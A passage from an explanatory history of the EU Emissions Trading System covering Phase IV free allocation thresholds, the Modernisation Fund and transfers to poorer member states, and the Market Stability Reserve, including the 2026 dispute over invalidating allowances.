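The grant does not change in 2023 because average output for 2021 and 2022 is only 10% away from the base. From 2024 it rises or falls by 138,600 allowances a year, worth €11 million at €80 each. The works is then 0.157 allowances short per tonne of clinker, as it was in 2021, whether it has grown or shrunk. Under the Phase III rules, the shrinking works would have kept all 693,000 allowances, and the growing one would have received more only if it had expanded its capacity.

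Because of the delay, a plant that cuts production receives more free allowances than its output warrants for two years, while a plant that expands receives too few. The European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025) lists this delay as one reason some plants still receive more free allowances than they need.

After the first adjustment, further changes to the grant depend on 5% steps in average output. For example, the grant changes again if average output falls from 22% below the base to 27% below. As a result, companies filed more than 3,900 applications a year in 2021–2024, about three times as many as before. National authorities notify the European Commission of the changes. In February 2026, the Commission published one such notification from Denmark, covering both new entrants and existing plants.

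### The threshold that remains

The Phase IV rules removed the large steps at 50%, 25% and 10%, but they still have a threshold at 15%. If the cement works averages 840,000 tonnes over two years, 16% below its base, its grant falls to about 582,000 allowances. Making another 22,000 tonnes in one of those years would raise the average to 851,000 tonnes and preserve the full grant of 693,000. The allowances saved are worth €8.9 million at €80 each, while the extra emissions cost €1.5 million. The company could therefore lose more than €300 on each extra tonne and still gain overall.

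More money is at stake here than the €2.2 million in the 2012 example. The step is smaller as a share of the grant, but an allowance now costs about ten times as much. Ordinary business cycles are also more likely to cut a plant's output by 15% than by half. A company with a growing plant has a similar reason to raise the plant's average output from 14% above the base to just over 15%. Companies must plan over two years, which makes such adjustments harder, and the steps beyond the first threshold are small. Still, it would be surprising if companies that moved clinker between plants when allowances cost €8 ignored the 15% threshold when they cost €80.

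The French institute I4CE had argued for steps of about 5% and for more recent output data, which it expected to prevent this behaviour. Branger and colleagues suggested instead that adding steps, with thresholds at 50%, 60% and 70%, might lead even more cement plants to raise output to reach the next threshold. They thought it simpler to make the grant proportional to output, which would remove the thresholds but change every plant's grant every year.

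### Fairness and the subsidy to output

A proportional grant removes the reward for reaching a threshold but subsidises every tonne of output. One more tonne of clinker raises two successive two-year averages by half a tonne each. Where the grant follows output closely, that tonne therefore earns the plant 0.693 allowances, half in each of the next two years. At €80 an allowance, this lowers the plant's carbon cost for the tonne from €68 to less than €13, which leaves customers little reason to use less cement.

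Inside the 15% band, by contrast, an extra tonne of output brings no allowances unless it takes the plant over the threshold. Two plants with the same technology can therefore face very different costs for one more tonne. The Phase IV rule has some of the drawbacks of both a fixed grant and an output subsidy.

The new rule is probably still better than the one it replaced. A company that halves its output eventually loses half of its grant, which was meant to keep production in Europe. Growing companies no longer have to buy all the allowances for their extra output just because they were smaller in the base period. Branger and colleagues note that many economists prefer auctions combined with a carbon charge at the border, and consider output-based grants the next best option if such a charge is impossible.

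Industries covered by the EU's new border levy received about 54% of free allowances in 2021–2025. They will lose these allowances as the levy replaces them, so their output subsidy is temporary. Other industries would keep the subsidy through the 2030s under the Commission's July 2026 proposal. According to HSF Kramer, the proposal would also require companies to return allowances if they move covered activities outside the EU. This would address relocation more directly than a cut based on average output.

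### A reserve that keeps growing

The Phase IV reserve opened in 2021 with 331.3 million allowances. Of these, 200 million came from the Market Stability Reserve and the rest were unallocated allowances from Phase III. Legislators had thus prepared for companies to need many extra allowances, but output fell during the pandemic and the energy crisis.

By mid-2025, changes in output, openings and closures had reduced free allocation for 2021–2025 by a net 173.7 million allowances. The Commission added back 2.3 million to correct errors in companies' data, bringing the total reduction to about 171.5 million, or 6% of the original amount. A year earlier, the total reduction had been 112.2 million, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)538* (2024). Because of the two-year average, most of the reduction fell in 2024 and 2025. These figures imply that the reserve had grown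 to around 500 million allowances.

Under current law, the 200 million allowances return to the Market Stability Reserve after 2030 if unused. Graichen and colleagues point out that the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive 2003/87/EC and Decision (EU) 2015/1814* (2026) would leave them in the new entrants' reserve. Their projections for 2031–2040 assume that companies do not use this reserve, and they warn that any release would add to a supply that already exceeds expected demand.

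The case for keeping the 200 million allowances in the reserve looks weak, although a larger reserve would protect companies if European industry recovered strongly. Without them, the reserve would still hold about 300 million. Graichen and colleagues expect free allocation of 890 million allowances in 2031–2035 under the proposal. If every existing plant produced 20% more than its base level throughout those five years, they would together need 178 million extra allowances. The rest of the reserve would be available to new plants, which claimed 114 million in the first half of Phase III.

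The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal. They and the Commission aim to reach an agreement in the first quarter of 2027.

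## 2013–2026: Shifting allowances and revenue to poorer member states

Under the national plans, a government that wanted more allowances had to ask for a larger total, as Poland did in Phase I and later in court. With a single cap, governments bargain over how many allowances each may auction, and an extra million for Poland means a million fewer for the others.

Like the division of free allowances among plants, this affects who gets the money but has little effect on where companies emit.

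### Dividing the right to auction

If governments had shared the auctions by past emissions alone, each would have received revenue roughly in line with what its companies had to pay. But a carbon price takes a larger share of national income in a poor country that burns a lot of coal. Emissions in several eastern states had also fallen sharply when their heavy industry collapsed in the 1990s, and a split based on 2005–2007 emissions would not have counted those earlier reductions.

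The 2009 directive therefore divided the auctions in Phase III into three parts:

- 88% according to past emissions;
- 10% mainly to lower-income states, for "solidarity and growth";
- 2% to nine states whose emissions in 2005 were at least 20% below their Kyoto base year.

The 10% works as a top-up on a state's share of the 88%. The directive set the top-up at 39% for Poland and 53% for Romania. Poland also received 27% of the final 2%. If Polish plants produced 10% of past emissions, close to their share in 2005, the calculation is:

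Poland's share = (88% × 10% × 1.39) + (2% × 27%) = 12.8%

That is 2.8 percentage points more than under a split by past emissions alone. The Commission expected governments to auction 8.2 billion allowances in Phase III, so the difference comes to about 227 million allowances, worth €1.8 billion at €8 each. Germany received nothing from the second and third parts, so it had 12% fewer allowances to auction than it would have had under a split by past emissions alone.

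In Phase IV, legislators dropped the 2% for early reductions and raised the main part to 90%. Poland is now entitled to 1.25 times (0.9 × 1.39) the allowances that past emissions alone would give it, and Romania to 1.38 times. Poland earned nearly €3.8 billion from its general auctions in 2025, according to Money.pl's *Miliardy dla Polski z unijnego systemu. Są świeże dane o ETS* (2026). If the same ratio applied to revenue, about €760 million of this came from the solidarity rule.

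### Free allowances for power stations that invest

Article 10c of the directive let some poorer states keep giving free allowances to power stations after 2012. These came out of the allowances that the government would otherwise have auctioned. In return, companies had to invest at least as much as the allowances were worth in modernising and diversifying the energy system, as Carbon Market Watch's *Fossil fuel subsidies from Europe’s carbon market* (2016) explains.

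Eight of the ten eligible states used this option in Phase III, including Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania. They gave away more than 479 million allowances from 2013 to 2018, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020). At €8 each, these were worth €3.8 billion.

Each government had to submit a national investment plan to the Commission. Companies could not use the money to meet growing demand for electricity, and if they built new capacity, they had to close an equal amount of less efficient capacity. But these conditions could not ensure that an investment was additional. A company that received €10 million of allowances and spent €10 million replacing a worn-out turbine met its obligation even if it would have replaced the turbine anyway. In that case the government had given up €10 million of auction revenue without getting any extra investment,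 and the outcome was even worse if the new turbine kept a coal plant open for longer.

The auditors found that most of the money went into refurbishing plants that burned hard coal or lignite. The chart they cite sorts the free allowances by the fuel of the power stations that received them, so it is better evidence of who benefited than of what they built. They also found that the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen much less in these states than in those without free allowances for power stations, and concluded that the free allowances had not promoted decarbonisation.

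The comparison of carbon intensity cannot establish this by itself. The states that used Article 10c were poorer, and some relied heavily on coal, so their power sectors might have changed slowly anyway. A 2015 study for the Commission concluded that nobody could evaluate the effect of the investments on emissions. In its reply to the audit, the Council of the European Union pointed out that the power sector had driven the fall in emissions under the cap in 2015–2019, but this was true of Europe as a whole and does not answer the audit's criticism of eight particular states.

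For Phase IV, legislators replaced the fixed investment plans with compulsory competitive bidding. Only Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania then chose to give free allowances to their power stations.

### How the Modernisation Fund works

The Modernisation Fund, which started in 2021, pays for energy investments in lower-income states by selling allowances from the common cap. Radečić (2026), in *Glass half full*, an analysis for the campaign group CEE Bankwatch Network, describes three sources of money:

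- 2% of all allowances for 2021–2030, for Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia;
- another 2.5% of allowances for 2024–2030, which legislators added in 2023 when they admitted Greece, Portugal and Slovenia;
- allowances that the beneficiary states choose to transfer from their own solidarity share or their Article 10c entitlement.

The Commission expects the Fund to raise about €57 billion by 2030 at an allowance price of €75. By Radečić's estimates, about €24 billion of this comes from allowances that six beneficiaries transferred to the Fund, including €10.8 billion from Romania and €9.7 billion from Czechia. These governments already had a right to those allowances, so the total overstates how much richer states contribute, and only about €33 billion is new redistribution.

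Poland has transferred nothing, so all of its expected €12.9 billion comes from the common cap. It receives 43.41% of the original 2% and 34.2% of the additional 2.5%. If the €33 billion were split by past emissions, Poland would receive roughly a tenth, or €3.3 billion, which is almost €10 billion less over the decade than it expects from the Fund.

Governments propose projects to the Modernisation Fund. The European Investment Bank (EIB) checks whether each proposal belongs to a priority category, such as renewable electricity, energy efficiency, storage, power grids or retraining in coal regions. At least 80% or 90% of the money, depending on its source, must go to priority projects, and the Fund can pay their full cost. It can pay at most 70% of the cost of other projects. The EIB examines the finances and expected emission cuts of these other projects, and an investment committee decides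 whether to recommend them. Thirteen of the committee's 18 members represent the beneficiary states. The Commission makes the final decision on every payment.

The table gives payments in millions of euros. The figures to the end of 2025 and the expected totals come from Radečić. EUbusiness' *€2.5 bn EU emission trading revenues invested in cleaner energy systems* (2026) reported the July 2026 payment on 2 July, and CDE Almería's *2 500 millones de euros de los ingresos del RCDE UE* breaks it down by country.

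| State | Paid 2021–2025 | Paid July 2026 | Expected total to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 6,776 | 637 | 14,378 |
| Czechia | 6,521 | 517 | 14,386 |
| Poland | 4,384 | 180 | 12,932 |
| Slovakia | 738 | 0 | 4,082 |
| Hungary | 543 | 552 | 2,449 |
| Croatia | 486 | 109 | 1,296 |
| Estonia | 349 | 45 | 815 |
| Lithuania | 341 | 169 | 1,309 |
| Bulgaria | 216 | 0 | 1,783 |
| Greece | 163 | 234 | 1,457 |
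| Slovenia | 77 | 20 | 289 |
| Latvia | 72 | 40 | 410 |
| Portugal | 15 | 81 | 1,241 |
| Total | 20,680 | 2,584 | 56,827 |

By the end of 2025, Bulgaria had drawn only 12% of its expected total and Slovakia 18%. Neither received anything in July 2026, and Radečić doubts that they can use all their money by 2030.

The Modernisation Fund pays governments, not the companies or public bodies that carry out the projects. A government usually still has to invite applications, select projects and sign contracts before it passes the money on (Ilisescu, Arnold and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of the Modernisation Fund*). If it takes too long, it must move the money to another approved investment.

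Technopolis Group's *Evaluation of the Modernisation Fund* (2026), a summary by one of the consultancies involved, puts the total cost of the approved investments at €71.7 billion by mid-2025, when the Fund had paid out €18.9 billion. The remaining €53 billion includes payments that the Fund plans to make later, so it does not show how much money the Fund had attracted from other sources.

### How much of the money went to gas

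The Modernisation Fund's rules have excluded coal since the 2023 revision. Before that, Bulgaria and Romania could have used the money for coal-fired district heating, but neither did. It is therefore fair to criticise Article 10c for supporting coal, but not the Modernisation Fund.

The rules also generally ban support for power stations that burn fossil fuels, but make exceptions for gas. A gas project paid for from the common cap must meet the EU's criteria for sustainable investment and contribute to energy security. It can draw only on allowances auctioned by the end of 2027, or 2028 for the newer source. These conditions do not apply to the allowances that states transfer themselves, although the EU's general state aid rules do. About 42% of the Fund's expected money therefore has almost no restrictions on gas.

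Radečić counts 39 investments that clearly support fossil fuels. They received €2.0 billion by the end of 2025, or 9.7% of all payments, with €891 million going to Romania and €837 million to Czechia. Mixed schemes worth another €815 million may also pay for gas. If all of that money went to gas, the fossil fuel share would be almost 14%.

His headline estimate is higher, at 21–35% for "harmful" investments. It includes €1.9 billion for burning waste and €329 million for biomass and biogas, which can be criticised on other grounds but are not coal or gas. Some of his classifications are also debatable. For example, the fossil fuel total includes €6 million to electrify equipment at Lithuania's liquefied gas terminal.

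Most of the fossil fuel projects increase demand for gas, often by replacing coal in plants that supply heat and power. A gas plant emits about half as much per MWh as a coal plant, so replacing coal with gas can cut emissions for years. The stronger objection is that the new plants may run for decades, while the cap is due to fall close to zero. Officials in Bulgaria and Romania argue that new gas plants will eventually burn hydrogen, but Radečić considers this highly unlikely because hydrogen will probably be expensive and scarce.

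The selection process did little to test these claims. Officials classified 29 of the 39 investments as energy efficiency, which made them priority projects. The EIB has to assess expected emission cuts only for non-priority projects.

Large payments have not always led to new gas plants either. In 2022 the Fund approved €253 million for a gas plant at Ișalnița in Romania and €167 million for another at Turceni. The owner has since replaced the Ișalnița project with battery storage, and the Turceni project was still out to tender four years later.

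In 2025 spending shifted toward energy efficiency, which received €4.2 billion, more than in the previous four years combined. Fossil fuels received €45 million. But governments expect the four fossil fuel investments approved that year to receive more than €648 million in total, so the €45 million figure overstates the shift.

### Did the transfers buy a tighter cap?

Poorer states plausibly accepted a stricter system because they shared in its revenue. Legislators adopted the single cap, the solidarity share and Article 10c in the same directive in 2009. In October 2014 the heads of government, who decide by consensus, agreed on a new emissions target for 2030, a faster decline in the cap and the 2% fund in a single set of conclusions. The 2023 revision set a target of cutting emissions under the cap to 62% below their 2005 level by 2030 and more than doubled the fund's share of new allowances.

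The 13 beneficiary states can also bargain with their votes. A law on emissions trading needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, so these 13 could block one by voting together.

This is evidence of a bargain, but it cannot show what the cap would have been without the transfers. Governments might have agreed to the same cap for less money, or some might have settled for exemptions. The bargain has not secured lasting support. In June 2026, 12 of the 13 beneficiaries called for a larger Fund that would continue after 2030. According to Radečić, the 12 included governments that had tried to dismantle the current carbon pricing rules.

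Even so, transferring auction rights was a much better way to accommodate poorer states than letting them issue more allowances. The roughly 227 million extra allowances that Poland could auction in Phase III did not raise the cap. If the Commission had accepted Poland's first national plan, total supply would have risen by 141 million allowances in three years. Some of the money paid for projects of doubtful value, but that is a reason for stricter conditions on spending rather than for ending the transfers.

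### The Commission's plan for 2031–2040

In July 2026 the Commission proposed continuing the Fund until 2040 with 2% of the cap, down from 4.5% in 2024–2030. Another 0.5% would go to the beneficiary states through a new Industrial Decarbonisation Bank. The bank would also reserve part of its 2028–2030 industry support for lower-income states, according to HSF Kramer.

Graichen and colleagues estimate the proposed cap for 2031–2040 at about 5.1 billion allowances, 2% of which is about 102 million. These allowances would raise €8 billion at €79.11 each, the price that S&P Global reported on the day of the proposal. The Fund's present shares of the common cap total about 440 million allowances, so poorer states would receive far less money through these shares unless the price rose several times over. They would also have less to be compensated for, because the proposal slows the cap's decline.

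Lower-income states would keep their 10% of the auctions, but the proposal would channel it through the Fund. Graichen and colleagues project that governments will auction at most about 3.8 billion allowances in the decade, so the Fund could receive up to 380 million allowances from this share. The Fund would then consist mostly of allowances that these states already auction for themselves, and their finance ministries would lose much of their freedom to decide how to use the revenue.

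The Commission would also change what the money can pay for and who can receive it:

- From 2031 the Fund could no longer support power and heat generation from fossil fuels, or infrastructure for transporting them.
- The priority categories would expand to include electrification, carbon capture and other industrial projects.
- Energy efficiency projects would have to cut energy use by at least 20%.
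- Non-priority projects could take only 5% of the money instead of 10%, and the Fund would pay at most half of their cost.
- Eligibility would depend on income per person in 2022–2024 and on emissions intensity. Slovenia would drop out because its income is now above 75% of the EU average.
- The Commission could suspend payments to a state that breached the rule of law.

The 20% requirement would make it harder to label a new gas boiler as an energy efficiency measure when it saves little energy. But the ban on fossil fuels would start only in 2031, and at the end of 2025 the Fund still had about €36 billion to pay out under the current rules.

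## 2014–2026: Backloading and the Market Stability Reserve

By the end of 2012, companies held almost two billion spare allowances. To reduce the supply quickly, the Commission proposed in November 2012 to postpone the auction of 900 million allowances, a measure known as backloading. Under the final schedule, governments auctioned 400 million fewer allowances than planned in 2014, 300 million fewer in 2015 and 200 million fewer in 2016. They were due to sell the postponed allowances in 2019 and 2020.

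Poland and much of heavy industry opposed the plan. They argued that a low price in a recession showed the market was working, and that companies could not plan if politicians changed the supply whenever they disliked the price. Supporters replied that the caps were based on growth forecasts from before the crisis, and that cheap allowances gave companies little reason to invest in cleaner plants. In April 2013 the European Parliament narrowly rejected the proposal, and the price fell sharply. Parliament approved an amended version in July, and the law took effect in early 2014.

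### Why postponing auctions was not enough

Backloading left the total number of allowances for 2013–2020 unchanged. A trader who in 2014 expects an allowance to cost €10 in 2020, and wants a return of 10% a year, will pay about €5.60 for one. If the 900 million allowances return to the market before the end of 2020, the expected 2020 price doesn't change, and neither does what the trader will pay. If they never return and the expected price rises to €15, the trader will pay about €8.50.

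Postponement alone could raise the price only if it made allowances scarce in the meantime. Some scarcity was possible because power companies need spare allowances to cover electricity they have already sold. But the surplus was more than twice the number of postponed allowances.

In October 2015 the Parliament and the Council adopted a law creating the Market Stability Reserve, a store of allowances that works by fixed rules. Budín (2026) writes in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* that the allowance price was then well below €10 and that the EU wanted to raise it. The reserve began operating in 2019. The authorities put the 900 million backloaded allowances into it instead of auctioning them.

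Cancelling those 900 million allowances would have removed almost all of the original excess, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) puts at 917 million in 2012. That figure counts only the surplus above 833 million, the level at which the authorities now start to withhold allowances. But new surpluses kept building up. By the end of 2024 the authorities had withheld another 2.7 billion allowances, and companies still held more than 1.1 billion spare ones. A one-off cancellation would have left most of this later surplus in the market.

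### How the Commission counts the surplus

The reserve depends on an official yearly figure, the total number of allowances in circulation:

allowances in circulation = allowances issued + international credits used − verified emissions − cancelled allowances

Allowances in the reserve do not count as issued. The latest figures come from the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

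| Position on 31 December 2025 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Allowances carried over from Phase II | 1,749.5 |
| Free allowances, 2013–2025 | 9,229.7 |
| Auctioned allowances | 8,779.4 |
| Allowances that governments used for national climate targets | 37.0 |
| Allowances sold for the NER300 programme | 300.0 |
| International credits used for emissions in 2013–2020 | 497.2 |
| Verified emissions, 2013–2025 | −19,568.6 |
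| Voluntarily cancelled allowances | −0.7 |
| Allowances in circulation | 1,023.5 |

The first row is smaller than the surplus of almost two billion at the end of 2012 because the Phase III allowances that the authorities sold early appear in other rows. Shipping and aviation have counted towards the total since 2024.

The count is a small difference between two very large numbers. A 1% error in verified emissions since 2013 would change it by almost 200 million allowances, about as much as the authorities will withhold over the next year. But verifiers check emissions plant by plant, and the number of allowances issued is known exactly.

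### The rule and four examples

The Commission publishes the count for 31 December around the end of the following May. Auctions change from September, for twelve months.

| Allowances in circulation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the count | At 1,200 million, withhold 288 million |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold everything above 833 million | At 900 million, withhold 67 million |
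| 400 to 833 million | Do nothing | At 600 million, no change |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million | At 350 million, release 100 million |

The figure of 1,096 million is where the first two rules give the same answer. Writing *N* for the count in millions:

*N* − 833 = 0.24 × *N*, so *N* = 833 / 0.76 = 1,096

At that point both rules withhold 263 million allowances. Before legislators added the middle band in 2023, the 24% rate applied to any count above 833 million. Crossing that threshold raised the number withheld from zero to 200 million allowances, worth €16 billion at €80 each. A similar threshold had led cement makers to adjust their output, but no single company could easily change the count for the whole market.

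The authorities withhold allowances only from auctions, so companies keep their free allowances and governments lose revenue. Each government gives up allowances in proportion to its share of the auctions. Until the end of 2030, this calculation excludes the extra allowances that lower-income states receive for solidarity and growth, so these states give up fewer allowances than they otherwise would.

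The rule responds slowly. If a recession began in January 2027, its effect would first appear in the count for 31 December 2027. Auctions would shrink from September 2028, 20 months after the recession began, and the adjustment would continue until August 2029, though a recovery could start well before then.

### The revisions of 2018 and 2023

The original intake rate was 12%. The threshold of 833 million follows from that rate, since 12% of 833 million is 100 million, the smallest amount the authorities were originally supposed to withhold. At that rate the reserve would have reduced the surplus slowly. With 1,750 million allowances in circulation, the authorities would have withheld 210 million in a year.

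In 2018, before the reserve opened, legislators doubled its intake rate to 24% for the first five years. They also introduced a rule called invalidation. From 2023, any allowances in the reserve above the number auctioned the previous year were to lose their validity permanently.

This threshold was hard to predict because it depended on the reserve itself. If the authorities withheld another 100 million allowances, the reserve grew and auctions fell by that amount. The drop in auctions lowered the next threshold equally, so up to 200 million more allowances could become invalid. In 2023 legislators replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one of 400 million and extended the 24% intake rate to 2030.

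Invalidation turned postponed allowances into a permanent reduction in supply. The 2.7 billion withheld allowances and the 900 million from backloading total 3.6 billion, of which 400 million remained in the reserve at the start of 2025. The difference matches the European Commission's figure of 3.2 billion invalidated by the end of 2024, though these rounded figures leave out smaller movements, such as the 200 million allowances that went to the new entrants' reserve. Another 270 million must have been invalidated a year later, because the authorities added that many during 2025 and the reserve again held exactly 400 million on 1 January 2026.

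The official count of allowances in circulation fell by 11% in 2025, from 1,148 million to 1,023 million. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that the count fell below the upper limit of the middle band for the first time. As a result, the authorities will withhold 190.5 million allowances between September 2026 and August 2027, down from 275.5 million over the previous twelve months. Without the band, they would have withheld 246 million.

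### The dispute over invalidation in 2026

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed ending invalidation. It argued that the old surplus had gone and that the market might run short of allowances after the mid-2030s, when a larger reserve would be useful. It also expected continued invalidation to raise prices immediately, because companies can bank allowances and therefore care about future supply. The Commission did no separate impact assessment for the proposal and relied on work for the wider reform it was planning for July.

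The Parliament and the Council both wanted to keep invalidation in some form, but on different terms.

| Date in 2026 | Position | When allowances in the reserve would lose their validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Commission | Never |
| September | Parliament | Above 650 million, from 1 February 2027 |
| 23 September | Council | Not before 2031, then above 800 million |
| 20 October | Agreement between Parliament and Council | Above 700 million, as soon as the new law applies |

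Parliament adopted its position by 367 votes to 240, with 59 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). The Council's position was closer to the Commission's for the rest of the decade (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). The compromise kept invalidation in force without a break, as Parliament wanted, at a threshold between Parliament's and the Council's figures. The two institutions also agreed to consider lowering the threshold gradually as part of the wider reform (Kefeli, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*, 2026).

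The Commission and Parliament each claimed that their approach would make the market more predictable. The Commission wanted to keep the allowances, while Parliament argued for continuing to cancel them, in a statement quoted by oEnergetice.cz's *European Parliament committee wants to continue cancelling emissions allowances*. Parliament had the better case on this point, since an unlimited reserve would tempt future legislators to release allowances whenever prices rose. But changing the threshold for the second time in three years also makes supply less predictable.

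Parliament approved the agreement on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. Szombathy (2026) reported the next day in *Reform von CO₂-Emissionshandel* that the Council still had to adopt it formally. The law will apply three days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal.

Conservative members had wanted the Commission's original version. The ECR Group, to which many of them belong, quoted its negotiator, Alexandr Vondra, calling Parliament's earlier decision to keep invalidation a missed opportunity to protect industry from price spikes. Ondřej Knotek, a Czech member who voted for the final deal, called it a small cosmetic change and expected no large immediate effect on prices, according to Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*. Markéta Gregorová of the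 Czech Pirates also supported the deal but would have preferred stricter invalidation.

Poland had wanted to end invalidation too but accepted the compromise to stop the losses quickly, according to UA.News' *EU to raise ETS allowance withdrawal threshold to 700 million*. About 16 million allowances a month were entering a reserve that was already full. A Polish diplomat described the 700 million threshold as mainly theoretical and said the main result was an end to further cancellations. At the current rate, the reserve would take about 19 months to grow from 400 million to the threshold, and the rate could fall if the surplus keeps shrinking.

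However, the threshold may matter by the end of the decade. Graichen and colleagues estimate that without invalidation, and with the other changes the Commission proposed in July, the reserve would hold about 800 million allowances at the end of 2030. A threshold of 700 million would then cancel about 100 million of them.

Knotek was probably right about the immediate effect. The authorities can normally release only 100 million allowances a year, so even a reserve of 400 million could supply the market at the full rate for four years. The extra 300 million would matter only if a shortage lasted longer than that or legislators raised the release rate.

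### The changes proposed in July

The Commission's wider reform proposal of July 2026 would also return the intake rate to 12% from 2028. The two main thresholds and the amount released would each fall by 4% a year from 2029. If each cut is 4% of the previous year's level, by 2040 the upper threshold would be about 510 million allowances, the lower threshold about 245 million and the yearly release about 61 million.

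The lower intake rate would matter most after a large shock. With 1,200 million allowances in circulation, the authorities would withhold 144 million at the 12% rate instead of 288 million at 24%. At 900 million, they would withhold 67 million at either rate, because that is less than 12% of the count. Graichen and colleagues project that the surplus will mostly stay in this middle band, so they find that the choice of rate makes little difference. But they warn that if emissions fall faster than expected, as has happened before, the lower rate would let a new surplus build up.

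The proposal would make releases more gradual. Under the current rules, the authorities release nothing if 401 million allowances are in circulation, but 100 million if 399 million are. Instead, they would release only the shortfall below 400 million, up to 100 million when the number in circulation fell to 300 million. The lower limit of 300 million would also decline by 4% a year from 2029.

The Commission also wants to correct the official count of allowances in circulation, starting in 2028. Between 2012 and 2023, airlines used 173 million more allowances than the authorities had issued for aviation. They covered the difference with allowances from power stations and factories, but the count still includes those 173 million.

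This correction would have affected the latest decision much more than halving the intake rate would. It would have lowered the 2025 count from 1,023 million to about 850 million, and the authorities would have withheld only 17 million allowances instead of 190 million. The count also includes 37 million allowances that governments cancelled to help meet national targets for emissions outside the system. Excluding these too would have lowered the count to 813 million, and the authorities would have withheld nothing. The correction is justified because companies cannot use allowances that airlines have already surrendered. Without it, the authorities have been withholding more allowances than an accurate count would have required.

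Graichen and colleagues support the declining thresholds but doubt that they fall fast enough. In 2019 the cap was about 125% above the upper threshold. Under the proposal, it would be about 10% above it in 2030 and about 40% below it in 2040. A surplus larger than the annual cap could therefore remain in the market in 2040 without the authorities withholding any allowances. Graichen and colleagues project that more than 600 million allowances will stay in circulation until 2040, so before then the authorities would release none of the allowances that the Commission wanted to save for a shortage.

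### Why the EU chose quantity triggers

The EU could instead have set a price floor by refusing to auction allowances below a minimum price. In the earlier example of plants A and B, the price halved from €30 to €15 when B lost customers. If all allowances had been auctioned with a floor of €20, the authority would have sold about 6,700 fewer than the original 160,000. A would have cut its emissions by 20,000 tonnes and B by 6,700 tonnes, and the price would have fallen only to €20. The authority would not have needed to estimate the surplus or wait for a yearly count.

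The Commission considered a price floor in its 2012 report on the carbon market. It objected that the system was designed to fix the quantity of emissions, and that a floor might make the price depend more on political decisions than on supply and demand. Governments would also have had to agree on the minimum price and keep revising it as technologies and fuel prices changed. A rule based on the surplus of allowances avoids open argument over the right price for a tonne of carbon dioxide.

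The EU probably also had a legal reason to choose a reserve over a minimum price. The EU treaty requires unanimity for environmental measures that are mainly fiscal. Opponents could have argued that a minimum price was a tax, which would have given Poland and other sceptical governments a possible veto. Whether a minimum price at auction counts as fiscal is open to dispute. The reserve was adopted under the ordinary environmental procedure, which requires only a qualified majority of governments.

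Legislators must choose the reserve's thresholds and rates, which weakens the argument about political decisions. In 2026 the institutions fought over 650, 700 and 800 million much as they might have fought over a minimum price. A €20 floor is also easier for a company to understand than the effect of a 24% intake on the price in 2030.

Another weakness is that allowances can be expensive even when the surplus is large. If companies expect a much stricter cap, they may buy allowances now and keep them. The price and the surplus then rise together, and the rule withholds more allowances even though the price is already high. The number of spare allowances that companies need also changes over time. Power companies that burn coal need a large stock to cover the electricity they have sold in advance. As they close those plants, they need fewer allowances, so a stock of 800 million becomes larger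 relative to what companies need.

A quantity rule has an advantage when nobody knows the right price. If clean technology becomes very cheap, a fixed floor could keep the allowance price higher than necessary to meet the cap. If legislators set the floor too low, as they might after a long period of low prices, it would have no effect. The reserve can reduce a large surplus in either case, but it cannot guarantee a particular price.

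The main system already has one price trigger, but it works only against sharp rises. If the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average over the previous two years, the authorities release 75 million allowances from the reserve. If the two-year average were €75, the six-month average would have to exceed €180. The EU's separate trading system for heating and road fuels, due to start in 2028, will have stronger protection against high prices. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* reports that the authorities will be able to release 40 million allowances, twice as many as originally planned, when the price rises above €45 in 2020 prices. The EU has used price triggers to protect buyers from high prices, but it has not guaranteed a minimum price to companies that invest in cutting emissions.

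## 2018–2026: Whether the reserve changes total emissions

If a government closes a coal plant that emits 1 million tonnes a year, total emissions do not change under a fixed cap. The owner no longer needs 1 million allowances a year, so the price falls slightly and other companies use the allowances, immediately or in a later year. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because sitting on a waterbed moves the water around without changing how much there is. A subsidy for wind farms or a recession has the same result.

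Under the 2018 revision of the Market Stability Reserve, allowances in the reserve could permanently lose their validity. The cap therefore came to depend on how many allowances companies left unused.

### What happens to a million spare allowances

Suppose the coal plant closes in 2018 and the 1 million allowances it would have used that year stay in the market as surplus. The official count is then 1 million higher than it would have been. The authorities withhold 24% of the count from auctions, so they sell 240,000 fewer allowances in the first year. That leaves the surplus 760,000 higher, and they withhold 24% of those 760,000 in the second year.

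| Year | Extra surplus at the start | Extra allowances withheld | Total withheld so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 2 | 760,000 | 182,400 | 422,400 |
| 3 | 577,600 | 138,600 | 561,000 |
| 4 | 439,000 | 105,400 | 666,400 |
| 5 | 333,600 | 80,100 | 746,400 |

The withheld allowances go into the reserve. If the reserve is already above its limit, an equal number become invalid. After five years, the closure has therefore reduced the total supply by about 750,000 allowances, and companies can still use the other 250,000 or so.

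The result depends on how long the authorities withhold allowances. If they stop after two years, the closure removes 42% of the million. If they continue for seven years, the last two at the original rate of 12%, it removes 80%. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, estimated that a tonne saved in 2018 would lower total emissions by 0.4 to 0.8 tonnes. He called the change temporary because the authorities withhold nothing once the surplus falls below 833 million. From then on, a plant closure again only leaves more allowances for others.

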